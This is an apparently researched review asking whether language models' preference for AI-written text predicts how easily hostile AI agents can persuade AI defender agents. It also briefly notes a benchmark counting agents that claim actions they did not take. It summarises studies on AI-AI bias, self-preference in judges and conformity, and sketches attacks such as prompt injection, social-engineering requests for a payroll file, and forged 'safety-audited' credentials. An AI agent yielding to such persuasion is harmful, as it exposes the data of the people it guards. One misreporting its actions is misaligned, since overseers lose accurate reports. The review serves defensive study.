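# Does Language Models' Preference for AI-Written Text Predict Whether AI Defenders Can Be Persuaded by Hostile AI?

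## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Companies now use these models to build agents, which read messages, operate tools such as email or file storage, and act for a person or a firm with little supervision. When a model chooses between two descriptions of the same thing, it often picks the one that a language model wrote. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave this tendency its name. The finding raises the concern that a hostile AI might persuade an AI agent guarding a system more easily than a hostile human could.

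### A kettle and a payroll file

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to buy a kettle, and the assistant finds two descriptions of the same kettle, one by the seller and one by a language model. It recommends the model's. An earlier version of the same study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI-AI Bias* (2024), includes almost exactly this test, using 109 products from an online shop. The researchers had a model reduce each seller's description to a list of features, then had a model write a new description from the list. They told the assistant that its client wanted a decision and that it had to choose one, "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". They did not tell it who had written each description.

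Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a file store and tells it not to give anyone the payroll file without a manager's sign-off. Another agent asks for the file without a sign-off, explaining that the auditors arrive at five and the manager is on a flight. The guarding agent refuses, but the other agent keeps offering new reasons and gets the file on its fourth try. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar test environments, in which a reviewing agent holds a written policy, a second agent submits a request that the policy gives grounds to reject, and the two exchange at most eight messages.

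A defender agent is one that its developers have trained and instructed to protect a system or its users' interests, so it must refuse some requests. Defenders already have to deal with other agents. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a beta feature that lets one agent start others and exchange messages with them. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026), Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that agents will increasingly replace people as the victims of hacks. The article adds that many recent incidents involved agents acting in unintended ways rather than breaking into one another.

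The argument from the kettle to the payroll file goes roughly like this. Both descriptions were of the same kettle, so the shopping assistant's preference must have come from the writing. A hostile AI's messages are also written by a model, and the defender runs on the same sort of model as the shopping assistant. The same preference should therefore affect how the defender responds to the request, giving a hostile AI an initial advantage over a human with the same story. Laurito and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would apply in both cases, a kind of halo effect in which reading model prose improves a model's disposition toward whatever the prose is about. If the effect is that general, it is hard to see why it would be limited to product descriptions.

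Security guidance also puts choices and actions side by side. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples of what a manipulated agent might do, and one is a skewed recommendation of an apartment while the other is a leak of the user's bank statements. (In both examples, though, an attacker has planted something in the material. Ordinary good prose is a milder thing.)

### How the two settings differ

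There are at least six differences between buying the kettle and releasing the file, and they do not all push the same way.

The most obvious difference is the stakes. The shopper gets the same kettle either way, while the company loses its payroll data if the defender is persuaded. A related difference is that only the payroll request has a right answer. Two descriptions of one product leave the assistant with a tie, which even a slight preference can settle. The policy already decides the payroll request, so a preference for the requester's prose would have to outweigh the policy. Finally, the shopping prompt forbade the assistant to decline, whereas the defender can always refuse and its instructions favor doing so. All three differences are reasons to expect the bias to matter less in the second setting.

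A hostile speaker is a harder case because it can study the defender's replies and adjust, whereas nobody wrote the kettle descriptions to defeat the assistant in particular. That could make AI speakers more dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI-AI bias, such as patience or skill at lying, but it could also reveal their hostility. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to treat another agent with suspicion once that agent is clearly acting with ill intent.

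Repeated turns probably favor the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender gives way to 2 percent of requests in human prose and 3 percent of requests in AI prose, and that each turn is an independent attempt. After eight attempts, the chances of at least one success are about 15 and 22 percent, so the gap grows from one percentage point to about seven. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender that has refused once may be more or less likely to refuse the next time.

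Finally, the assistant only states a choice, while the defender has to act. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scams aimed at personal agents, counts an attack as successful only if the agent's use of its tools loses money or leaks sensitive information. It separately counts cases where an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. A recommendation, like any verbal agreement, is therefore a poor proxy for actually releasing a file.

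### Models, channels and injected instructions

After its initial training, a language model does little more than continue text, such as completing a half-written recipe. Post-training turns it into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of intended model behavior, describes the model's input as a conversation, which is a list of messages each labeled with a role that marks its source. The model plays one participant, the assistant.

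Developers turn the assistant into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the output and continues until it has finished the task. Some actions taken with tools, such as sending an email, are hard or impossible to undo.

A defender's habit of refusing comes largely from post-training, and it is only as dependable as that training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not yet fully match the spec, including that training cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then fail in new situations.

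All of this text reaches the model in one stream, so the agent needs to distinguish instructions from information. The channel is the place a message occupies in the agent's input (developer instruction, user request, tool output or message from another agent), and it affects how much authority the message carries. By default, OpenAI gives tool output and quoted text no authority. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and treats instructions inside documents or search results as information.

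An AI speaker can be on either side of this line. When one copy of Claude directs several others, it is their principal, and what they send back to it is only information. Knowing that a message came from an AI therefore doesn't settle how much weight the message deserves. For the same reason, an experimenter who replaces a human speaker with an AI may change the channel by accident, and then mistake a difference in authority for a difference in trust.

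In a prompt injection attack on this arrangement, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and hopes the agent will obey them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to mixing developer instructions and outside data in one natural-language text with no reliable boundary between them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works for the user, and an outside source that has no right to direct the agent but does so anyway.

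Prompt injection and argument have become more alike. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through tactics such as false identities and invented urgency. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and deals with strangers, some of whom lie.

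Adversarial persuasion is a hostile party's attempt to use arguments, appeals or false claims to make an agent act against its instructions. It can happen through injection or in open conversation. In the study by He and colleagues, which covers open conversation, the attacker can send messages from outside but cannot tamper with the agent's instructions or tool outputs. Smith and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which uses arguments and framing, from deception, which plants false beliefs, and coercion, which uses threats. Adversarial persuasion includes both persuasion and deception in their sense.

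Vulnerability is how much more often a defender does what it was told not to do when an adversary asks than when nobody presses it. The comparison matters because some defenders are careless and would release the file to anyone. Vulnerability alone does not show whether AI or human adversaries succeed more often. A defender that yields to half of the AI adversaries and half of the human ones is highly vulnerable but favors neither group.

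### Style, labels and self-preference

"Favoring AI" can mean favoring how AI writes or favoring AI speakers. A style effect is a change in a model's response caused by how a text is written, with its content and stated author held fixed. A label effect is a change caused by what the model is told about the author, with the text held fixed. The kettle test concerns style, since the assistant saw no author's name. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested labels by showing models the same wrong answers from a group of peers and changing only whether the peers appeared as AI assistants or as human participants. They draw a security conclusion, calling group identity a "manipulation surface" for multi-agent systems.

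Human attackers can also exploit both effects. A human thief can paste in a chatbot's draft and, unless the system checks identities, sign it as an audit agent. Similarly, Laurito and colleagues expect AI agents and humans with AI help to have the advantage in markets.

AI-AI bias, which covers both effects, is a language model's tendency to favor text by language models, or speakers identified as AI, over human equivalents of the same quality. Self-preference is a model's narrower tendency to favor its own output over other text of equal quality, including text by other models. The two are easy to confuse. Even the 2024 paper was subtitled "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", although its models also judged text that other models had written.

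Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separates them with a simple equation. Let y_ij be the share of trials in which model j, as chooser, prefers model i's text to the human text. Then

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the extra appeal of model i's writing to every chooser, b_j is chooser j's general lean toward model text, γ is the extra appeal that applies only when a model judges its own writing, and e_ij is noise. If γ is large, an attacker should find out which model the defender runs on and write with the same one. If a_i is large, the attacker can use model i against every defender. If b_j is large, the attacker should target defender j.

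### Three meanings of "predicts"

To say that AI-AI bias predicts vulnerability is to make at least one of three claims.

Message-level prediction is the claim that the features of AI-written text that make a language model more likely to choose an option also make it more likely to comply with a request. One could test this by having a model rewrite a clerk's clumsy request for the payroll file several times, keeping the facts the same. The test is whether rewrites with the features that lead models to choose a kettle from its product description also get the file released more often.

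The source-level prediction is that a defender complies more when it believes the sender is an AI. The comparison uses identically worded requests and changes only the sender, from "Dana in audit" to "audit agent".

Model-level prediction is the claim that models with more AI-AI bias are more vulnerable than models with less. Testing it requires ranking many models by how often they choose AI-written descriptions and by how much adversarial pressure raises their rate of forbidden releases, then comparing the two rankings.

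Any one of these can hold without the other two. Imagine two defenders, one with strong AI-AI bias and one with weak AI-AI bias. Neither ever releases the file without being pressed. The table gives invented rates of release under pressure.

| What is true | Defender's bias | Human wording, human label | AI wording, human label | Human wording, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-level only | Strong | 4% | 8% | 4% |
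| Message-level only | Weak | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Source-level only | Strong | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Source-level only | Weak | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Model-level only | Strong | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Model-level only | Weak | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the last pair of rows, the bias predicts vulnerability even though neither AI wording nor an AI label makes a request more persuasive. A common cause could produce this pattern. For example, hasty post-training might leave a model with both a strong preference for AI-written text and weak refusals. Someone choosing a model to guard a file store could then use the kettle test as a simple warning sign. The worry about hostile AI would still be mistaken, because the more vulnerable defender would yield to humans just as often as to AIs. That worry is justified only if the message-level or the source-level claim is true. Rewriting incoming requests in a neutral style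 would help against the message-level effect, and hiding the sender's identity would help against the source-level effect.

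## Experiments on choosing and judging text

The inference that hostile AI could persuade AI defenders starts from experiments measuring models' preference for AI-written text. In some, a model chose a product, a paper or a job applicant from descriptions. In others, a model graded answers, including its own.

### Products, abstracts and films

In the published version of their study, Laurito and colleagues used the 109 products, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models each wrote a rival text for every item, and the same five then chose between the human text and a rival. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages below describe older models.

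The writing models sometimes started from different facts than the human writers. For a product, they had the list of features described earlier. For a paper, they had the full text without its abstract, plus a word limit, because without one their abstracts were two or three times as long as the originals. For a film, they had only the title and year, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the plot in training. The product experiment therefore comes closest to isolating a style effect. Two summaries of the same film can cover different parts of the story, so a model that picks one may be responding to its content rather than its style.

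The researchers asked the model which product to recommend, which paper to put in a literature review or which film to buy, but never which text was better written. They presented each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They then used a second query to extract the choice from the model's free-text answer, and left out answers that contained no clear choice.

If the model-written texts were better, preferring them would be good judgment. To check this, the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, compare the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the human texts without knowing who had written which. They counted as bias only how much more often the models chose model-written text than these people did.

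| Items | Writer of the rival text | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The product result stands out because people and models favored different text. People also favored GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, but less than the models did. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between people and models.

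The human baseline is weak because it comes from only thirteen assistants, as the researchers acknowledge. The assistants, unlike the models, could also answer "no preference." In their 2024 version, Laurito and colleagues included those answers in the total when they computed the human percentages, although they dropped the models' unclear answers. Excluding the "no preference" answers would raise the human figure in that version from 60 to 65 percent for GPT-4's abstracts and from 28 to 30 percent for its product descriptions. If the published figures follow the same rule, the gap between humans and models on abstracts is somewhat smaller than it looks, but the gap on products is far too large for this to matter.

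In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned the interpretation. Yu pointed out that the models weren't told who wrote each text, so they might have responded to surface patterns in style without recognizing that an AI wrote the text. Yu added that human texts, especially amateur ones, might read as less polished even when the substance is equal, and asked for a comparison with expert writing.

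Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that much of the human writing was expert, since shops often hire professionals to describe products and academics put effort into abstracts. They also noted that the human baseline exists to catch differences in quality. They largely conceded Yu et al.'s first point, accepting that the models may be reacting to a characteristic AI style through the halo effect mentioned earlier. They still called this a defect, because the style of a description is not evidence about the product.

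That seems right, but it limits what the experiment can support. The mistake is harmless when the choice is between two descriptions of the same kettle, but it would be serious if a defender took fluent prose as evidence that the auditors were real. The experiment doesn't show whether any defender does this, which is the message-level question, and it has no bearing on the source-level claim.

### A shared taste

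To test whether models prefer AI text in general or each prefers its own, Žatuchin rebuilt three five-by-five grids of percentages from the public counts, which cover 21,828 valid trials in total. There is one grid for each kind of item, and each pairs the five writers with the five choosers. The own-model premium is γ in the equation given earlier. In a complete grid, γ is estimated as the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty.

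On products, those averages were 78.8 and 77.5 percent, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points on abstracts and 5.4 on films. Pooled over the three grids, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Žatuchin also reassigned the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways and recomputed the premium each time. Seventeen of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily have produced it.

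Žatuchin used simulations to estimate how large a premium the experiment could detect. The pooled test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of five points and an 80 percent chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, so its null result does not rule out a premium of two or three points. The film grid on its own had only a 42 percent chance of detecting a premium of five points.

Žatuchin rightly treats the cell, rather than the individual trial, as the unit of analysis. The cells varied about four times as much as random error in the trials would predict. When GPT-3.5 chose among film summaries by GPT-4, for example, separate runs of the same cell gave 54, 66 and 70 percent. A standard regression on the individual trials puts the pooled own-model effect 3.9 standard errors above zero, but this overstates the evidence because it treats thousands of trials from a few unstable cells as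 independent observations.

Žatuchin declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share the same taste is relevant to that business. The counts are public, so anyone can recompute the result.

In the grids, all five choosers shared a strong preference for certain writers. Each picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55 and 76 percent. Within a grid, the most and least appealing writers were 18 to 26 points apart. The data give no sign that models recognize text from their own or related models. If the same shared preference affected compliance, a hostile AI would gain little or nothing extra by running on the defender's own model.

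An own-model premium does appear in a different kind of experiment. Žatuchin applied the same test to a four-by-four grid that Tan and colleagues published in 2024, in which a model answered a question after reading one passage from a search and one written by a model. The premium for the reader's own passage was 14.8 points. But a model puts its existing beliefs into the passage it writes, so a reader that follows its own passage may just be following those beliefs. This could matter for defense in a different way from shared style, because an attacker running on the same model might share the defender's false beliefs and build a story on them.

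Models don't prefer AI-written text in every setting, either. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, models that saw no author's name picked the AI text between 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time across three versions of the test. The preference models show in product listings seems to disappear in literary prose. A request for a payroll file doesn't resemble either very closely, so it is hard to say which result better predicts how a model would respond to one.

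Žatuchin's review of the literature up to September 2026 mentions no repetition of the experiment on newer models, which may behave differently. The closest study it covers is by Wu and colleagues, who derived rules describing which web page features are preferred by search engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude, and found that the engines shared 79 to 84 percent of them. This overlap is consistent with shared preferences, but the study compares web pages with one another and has no human baseline like the one Laurito and colleagues used.

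### How easily the order of the options overrides the taste

Many models tend to pick either the first option or the last. Llama 3.1 70B took the first product 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 took the first film just as often. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring the human or the AI text, but it pulls every percentage toward 50. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model takes the first option in 80 percent of cases and picks the AI text in 90 percent of the rest. Its overall score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent, even though it strongly prefers the AI text when position doesn't decide its choice.

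Žatuchin could check this in the 27 runs that recorded the texts' positions. In the median run, the model chose a different text on 40 percent of the items when the two texts switched places. In the most extreme run, it did so on 84 percent. Excluding those items changed a cell by 14.5 points on average and by 42 at most. Llama's preference for its own product descriptions, for instance, rose from 63 to 83 percent. The estimate of γ is more reliable than the single cells because, in the rows Žatuchin could check, models chose by position about as often when judging their own text as when judging another's.

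The true preference may be stronger than the published percentages, as Laurito and colleagues say. But swapping the order of the options overrode the preference on about two items in five, so it cannot be very strong on those items. An explicit rule against releasing a file ought to influence a model more than the order of two paragraphs does. That is some reason to doubt that a preference for AI-written text would often override a policy, though it is an inference rather than a measurement.

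The habit of choosing by position also complicates any ranking of models by bias. In the 2024 version, Laurito and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen1.5-4B, that looks nearly unbiased because it chose AI text only 50 to 56 percent of the time, while larger models often exceeded 80 percent. But it also chose the first product 68 percent of the time and the first abstract only 27 percent, so its low score may mean only that the texts had little effect on its choices. That would not make it a good defender, so the model-level prediction needs a measure of bias that does not come out low just because a model ignores the texts.

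### Screening job applicants

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing when evaluating job applicants. They took 2,245 resumes that job seekers had written before language models were widely used. For each resume, a model read everything except the opening summary and wrote a new summary, within a length range typical of the human ones. The same model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, both describing the same person, and picked the stronger one.

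The published percentages are the difference between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one, so a bias of 82 percent means that it picked its own 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points.

To separate bias from better writing, the researchers first ran a regression that controlled for length, tone, sentence structure and overlap with the rest of the resume. The five larger models still favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 points, with GPT-4o the highest. Mistral-7B favored its own by 28 points and Llama 3.2 3B by about 12. An earlier version presented at a conference (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) put the range at 68 to 92 percent. Next, 18 people each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o,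 DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these people thought the applicant's was better.

These controls are more careful than those in the product experiment, but a regression can adjust only for measured qualities, and only three people judged each comparison. The prompt also asked which summary was stronger in its overall presentation of skills and experience, so the writing was a legitimate basis for the choice, unlike in the product experiment, where it gave the shopping assistant no information about the kettle.

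Xu and colleagues call the result self-preference, but a general preference for model text would have produced the same numbers, because no model chose between a human summary and one by a different model. When models chose between their own summary and another model's, most of the preference disappeared. After the regression, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama's and 12 over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. Measured against the human judgments, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries. These results fit the shared preference that Žatuchin found, perhaps with a modest self-preference in DeepSeek.

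The researchers also simulated a shortlist. A model chose four out of ten resumes, two for each of five candidates, one with the human-written summary and one with the model's. Depending on the occupation, resumes with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the list.

Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling the models not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the resumes lowered it from 79 to 30 points in Llama, but only from 82 to 61 in GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 in DeepSeek. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote lowered it to between 23 and 30 points in all three. Xu and colleagues explain both results by self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. The vote is poor evidence for that, because replacing the small models with two coin flips would halve any preference, whatever its cause. The effect of the instruction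 is more informative, but the instruction also told the models to focus on the quality of the content, which could weaken a preference for style without affecting self-recognition.

### Do judges recognize their own writing?

Developers often have one model grade the output of another, since human graders are slow and expensive. These judges tend to rate their own answers highly, and research into why they do this has gone further than research on AI-AI bias. If judges favor text because they recognize its author, a defender might likewise respond to who wrote a message as well as to how it reads.

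Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, argued that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that come with human summaries, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize the articles. They then showed each model two summaries, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the better one in some trials and the one it had written in others. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy.

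The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90 percent accuracy. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. To check whether any training on pairs of summaries would have had this effect, they trained further versions to compare length, count vowels or judge readability. The results for those versions fell along the same line.

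They present this as evidence of a causal link, but not proof. They also had no independent measure of which summaries were better. Instead, they argue that when two models compare their summaries of the same articles and their scores for themselves add up to more than 100 percent, at least one model must overrate its own summaries. All three models favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, which a general preference for AI text would also produce. Two later studies that Žatuchin reviews found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

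### Familiar text

The rival explanation is that models favor text they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. A model reads text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

where x_t is the token at position t. If a model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more familiar text.

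In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether models favor their own answers, using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared the answers of two models. Eight of those models served as judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three weaker models slightly undervalued their own answers.

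Part of that difference may come from how hard the cases were to judge. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so the few it lost were probably close, and any judge would agree with people less often on close comparisons.

The test of familiarity used the six judges whose probabilities were available. Five of them clearly favored answers with lower perplexity, and in four this tendency was stronger than in people. For four of the six, whether the judge had written the answer itself made no noticeable difference. Since each judge's own answers were more familiar to it on average, Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may just be a preference for familiar text. A weakness is that the test excludes GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not expose its probabilities. Newer Llama models showed the same sensitivity to perplexity.

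Familiarity would explain a shared preference fairly well. Models learn from similar text and go through similar post-training, so prose that one model predicts easily will often be easy for others to predict. But familiarity also implies at least a small bonus for a model's own text, which should be the most familiar. Žatuchin's result is compatible with a bonus of up to about four points in the product, abstract and film data. Measuring the perplexity of those texts for each chooser would show whether the two findings agree.

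An example from Wataoka and colleagues suggests another cause. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may favor answers that follow the policies it learned in training. If so, this preference could make defenders harder to persuade, not easier, because they should dislike requests to break their rules even when the prose is familiar.

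### Corrections for quality and difficulty

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested self-preference on mathematics, programming and factual questions with checkable answers. According to Žatuchin's summary, they found that most of the self-preference of strong judges was warranted because their answers were correct.

That leaves the cases in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed that these are, by construction, questions the judge could not answer. A student who fails an open question may also guess when the same question comes back as multiple choice. To separate guessing from favoritism, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The bias is then

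Δ(x) = s(x, own, R) − s(x, other, R)

where s is the probability that the judge picks the first answer over a reference answer R to question x. If the judge is merely confused, it should pick both wrong answers equally often and Δ should be near zero.

They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained, and in 44 percent of the experiments it was zero or negative. In the abstract, the complementary figure, 89.6 percent, appears with a different claim, but the body and conclusion both support this reading. Some models still had a clear bias. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62 percent of the time, about 19 percentage points more often than another model's wrong answer.

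The evidence of recognition from news summaries held up worst. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries just under half the time, and picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. There were only 59 cases in one collection and 104 in the other. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, so its preferences may have affected the results.

The control also changed how the models ranked by bias. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B moved from near the bottom to the top. A ranking that depends so heavily on the correction is of little use for predicting vulnerability until researchers agree on which correction is right.

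Effects in other studies are also modest and uneven. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. According to Žatuchin, eight judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied open-ended tasks in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), and Žatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

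Models from the same family may favor one another slightly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, had judge models from four families grade answers they had not written. According to Žatuchin, the study found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for answers from the judge's own family. His own test for a family effect included only one pair of models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result was slightly negative, but the test had too little data to rule out an advantage as large as the one in *Who Judges Matters*.

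Roytburg and colleagues compare one model's text with another's, so any preference that favors both cancels out in the subtraction. Their result makes it less likely that models prefer AI text because they recognize their own. It provides very little evidence about how strongly models prefer AI text to human text, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI-AI bias has shrunk along with self-preference.

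### What these experiments leave out

A defender's main job is to refuse, but experiments on choice mostly discard refusals. Laurito and colleagues excluded answers without a clear choice from their percentages, and took a high rate of such answers as a reason to change the prompt. This is sensible for measuring preferences, but a model that declined every time would add nothing to the results, even though it might be an excellent defender.

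Like the kettle test, the hiring and judging experiments had no adversary, and none of the options broke a rule. Job applicants want to be hired, but these applicants could not respond to a rejection with a better argument. A judge that chose a wrong solution to a programming problem made a real error, but the error had no consequences for the judge or its user.

The judging experiments contain one hint that a preference for AI-written text might matter when the right answer is unclear. The wrong choices that Roytburg and colleagues studied arose on questions the judge could not answer. A defender with a clear policy doesn't face that difficulty, so an attacker would naturally try to make the case unclear, for example by claiming that the manager has already approved the release by phone. A preference for the attacker's prose might then have more influence on the defender's decision. No experiment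 described so far tests this.

Panickssery and colleagues briefly considered a model defending itself against another model. They worried that an attacker that recognized the defender as similar to itself would no longer face a black box. It could, for instance, work out which arguments would succeed by considering how it would respond to them. That advantage comes from the attacker's information about the defender and would exist even if the defender had no preference for AI text.

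## Experiments that tell a model whether the speaker is an AI

Testing the source-level prediction requires experiments that keep the message the same and change only its stated source, and several research groups have run them. Models favored the AI source in some experiments and the human source in others, depending heavily on the task they were given.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

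The clearest evidence that models favor AI speakers comes from Soffer and colleagues, who adapted a 1950s psychology experiment by Solomon Asch. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors on about 32 percent of trials. In the new version, a model reads a multiple-choice question and the answers of seven earlier participants, who all chose the same wrong option. Each participant is only a line of text with a letter and no argument.

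The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. There were nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Before each trial, the model answered the same question alone in a separate conversation, and only the questions it got right counted. The measure is therefore

conformity rate = (trials in which the model switched to the peers' wrong answer) / (trials on questions it had answered correctly alone)

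When the peers had no labels, the models switched 13.3 percent of the time. In the labeled version, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a group study where some participants were AI assistants "like you" and others were human. The rate rose to 17.4 percent when all seven peers were labeled as AI. When all seven were labeled as human, it was 11.8 percent, which is not significantly different from the unlabeled rate. The source-level prediction depends on the difference between the AI-label and human-label rates, which was 5.6 percentage points (95 percent interval, 3.4 to 7.8).

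The gap is real, but it may be due to group membership rather than to the peers being AIs, because the prompt also describes the AI peers as being like the model. Soffer and colleagues ran the same test with two meaningless groups, Blue and Green, and with model families, where the other group was always GPT.

| How the prompt divided the participants | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group | Gap in points |
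|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |

An arbitrary color produced a gap more than twice as large as the one between AIs and humans. In the last row, the models followed GPT peers less often than peers with no label, even though every participant is an AI. By these numbers, a hostile agent that introduced itself to a Qwen defender as a GPT model could be less persuasive than a human. A tendency to follow one's own group fits these results better than a tendency to follow AIs.

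Models did not discount humans the way they discounted other outsiders. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-training may teach models to take human input seriously, or the models may have assumed that the unlabeled participants were human, in which case the human label added no information.

In a further test, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiment, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. But when six AI peers were wrong and one human was right, the models adopted the wrong answer 20.0 percent of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. A correct AI peer made no clear difference. The increase with a human dissenter only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. It should still concern anyone who plans to have one human reviewer object among several agents. Dissenters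 from the other color or the other model family increased conformity even more, so this also looks like an effect of groups in general.

### Reasoning and credentials

All of these rates come from models that had to reply with only a letter. When the researchers told the models to explain their reasoning before answering, the rate without labels fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. It was 8.1 percent with AI peers and 7.4 percent with human peers. This gap of 0.8 points is not significant, and its interval, from −0.5 to 2.1, lies well below the original gap of 5.6. The human dissenter also became effective, lowering conformity to an AI majority from 8.1 to 6.9 percent.

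A defender that reasons before it acts may therefore be fairly safe from this effect. Soffer and colleagues are cautious about relying on that, because operators may limit reasoning or turn it off to save money, and because a model's written reasoning often leaves out the cues that influenced its answer.

Claims about safety had a larger effect than claims about being an AI. One version of the labels described peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems, and another described them as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents. Averaged over the two wordings, when the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, models adopted the wrong answer 19.6 percent of the time if the peers had the credential and 6.2 percent if they lacked it. When the prompt told the model that it also had the credential, the figures were 23.5 and 2.9 percent. The highest rate was 35.8 percent, when a model with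 the credential faced a wrong majority that also had it and one peer without it who gave the right answer.

Trusting an audited system more than an unaudited one is reasonable, but the model could not check the credential. It was just a phrase in the prompt, so any attacker could claim it. The researchers ran the credential tests only without reasoning, so it is unknown whether reasoning would also protect against false credentials.

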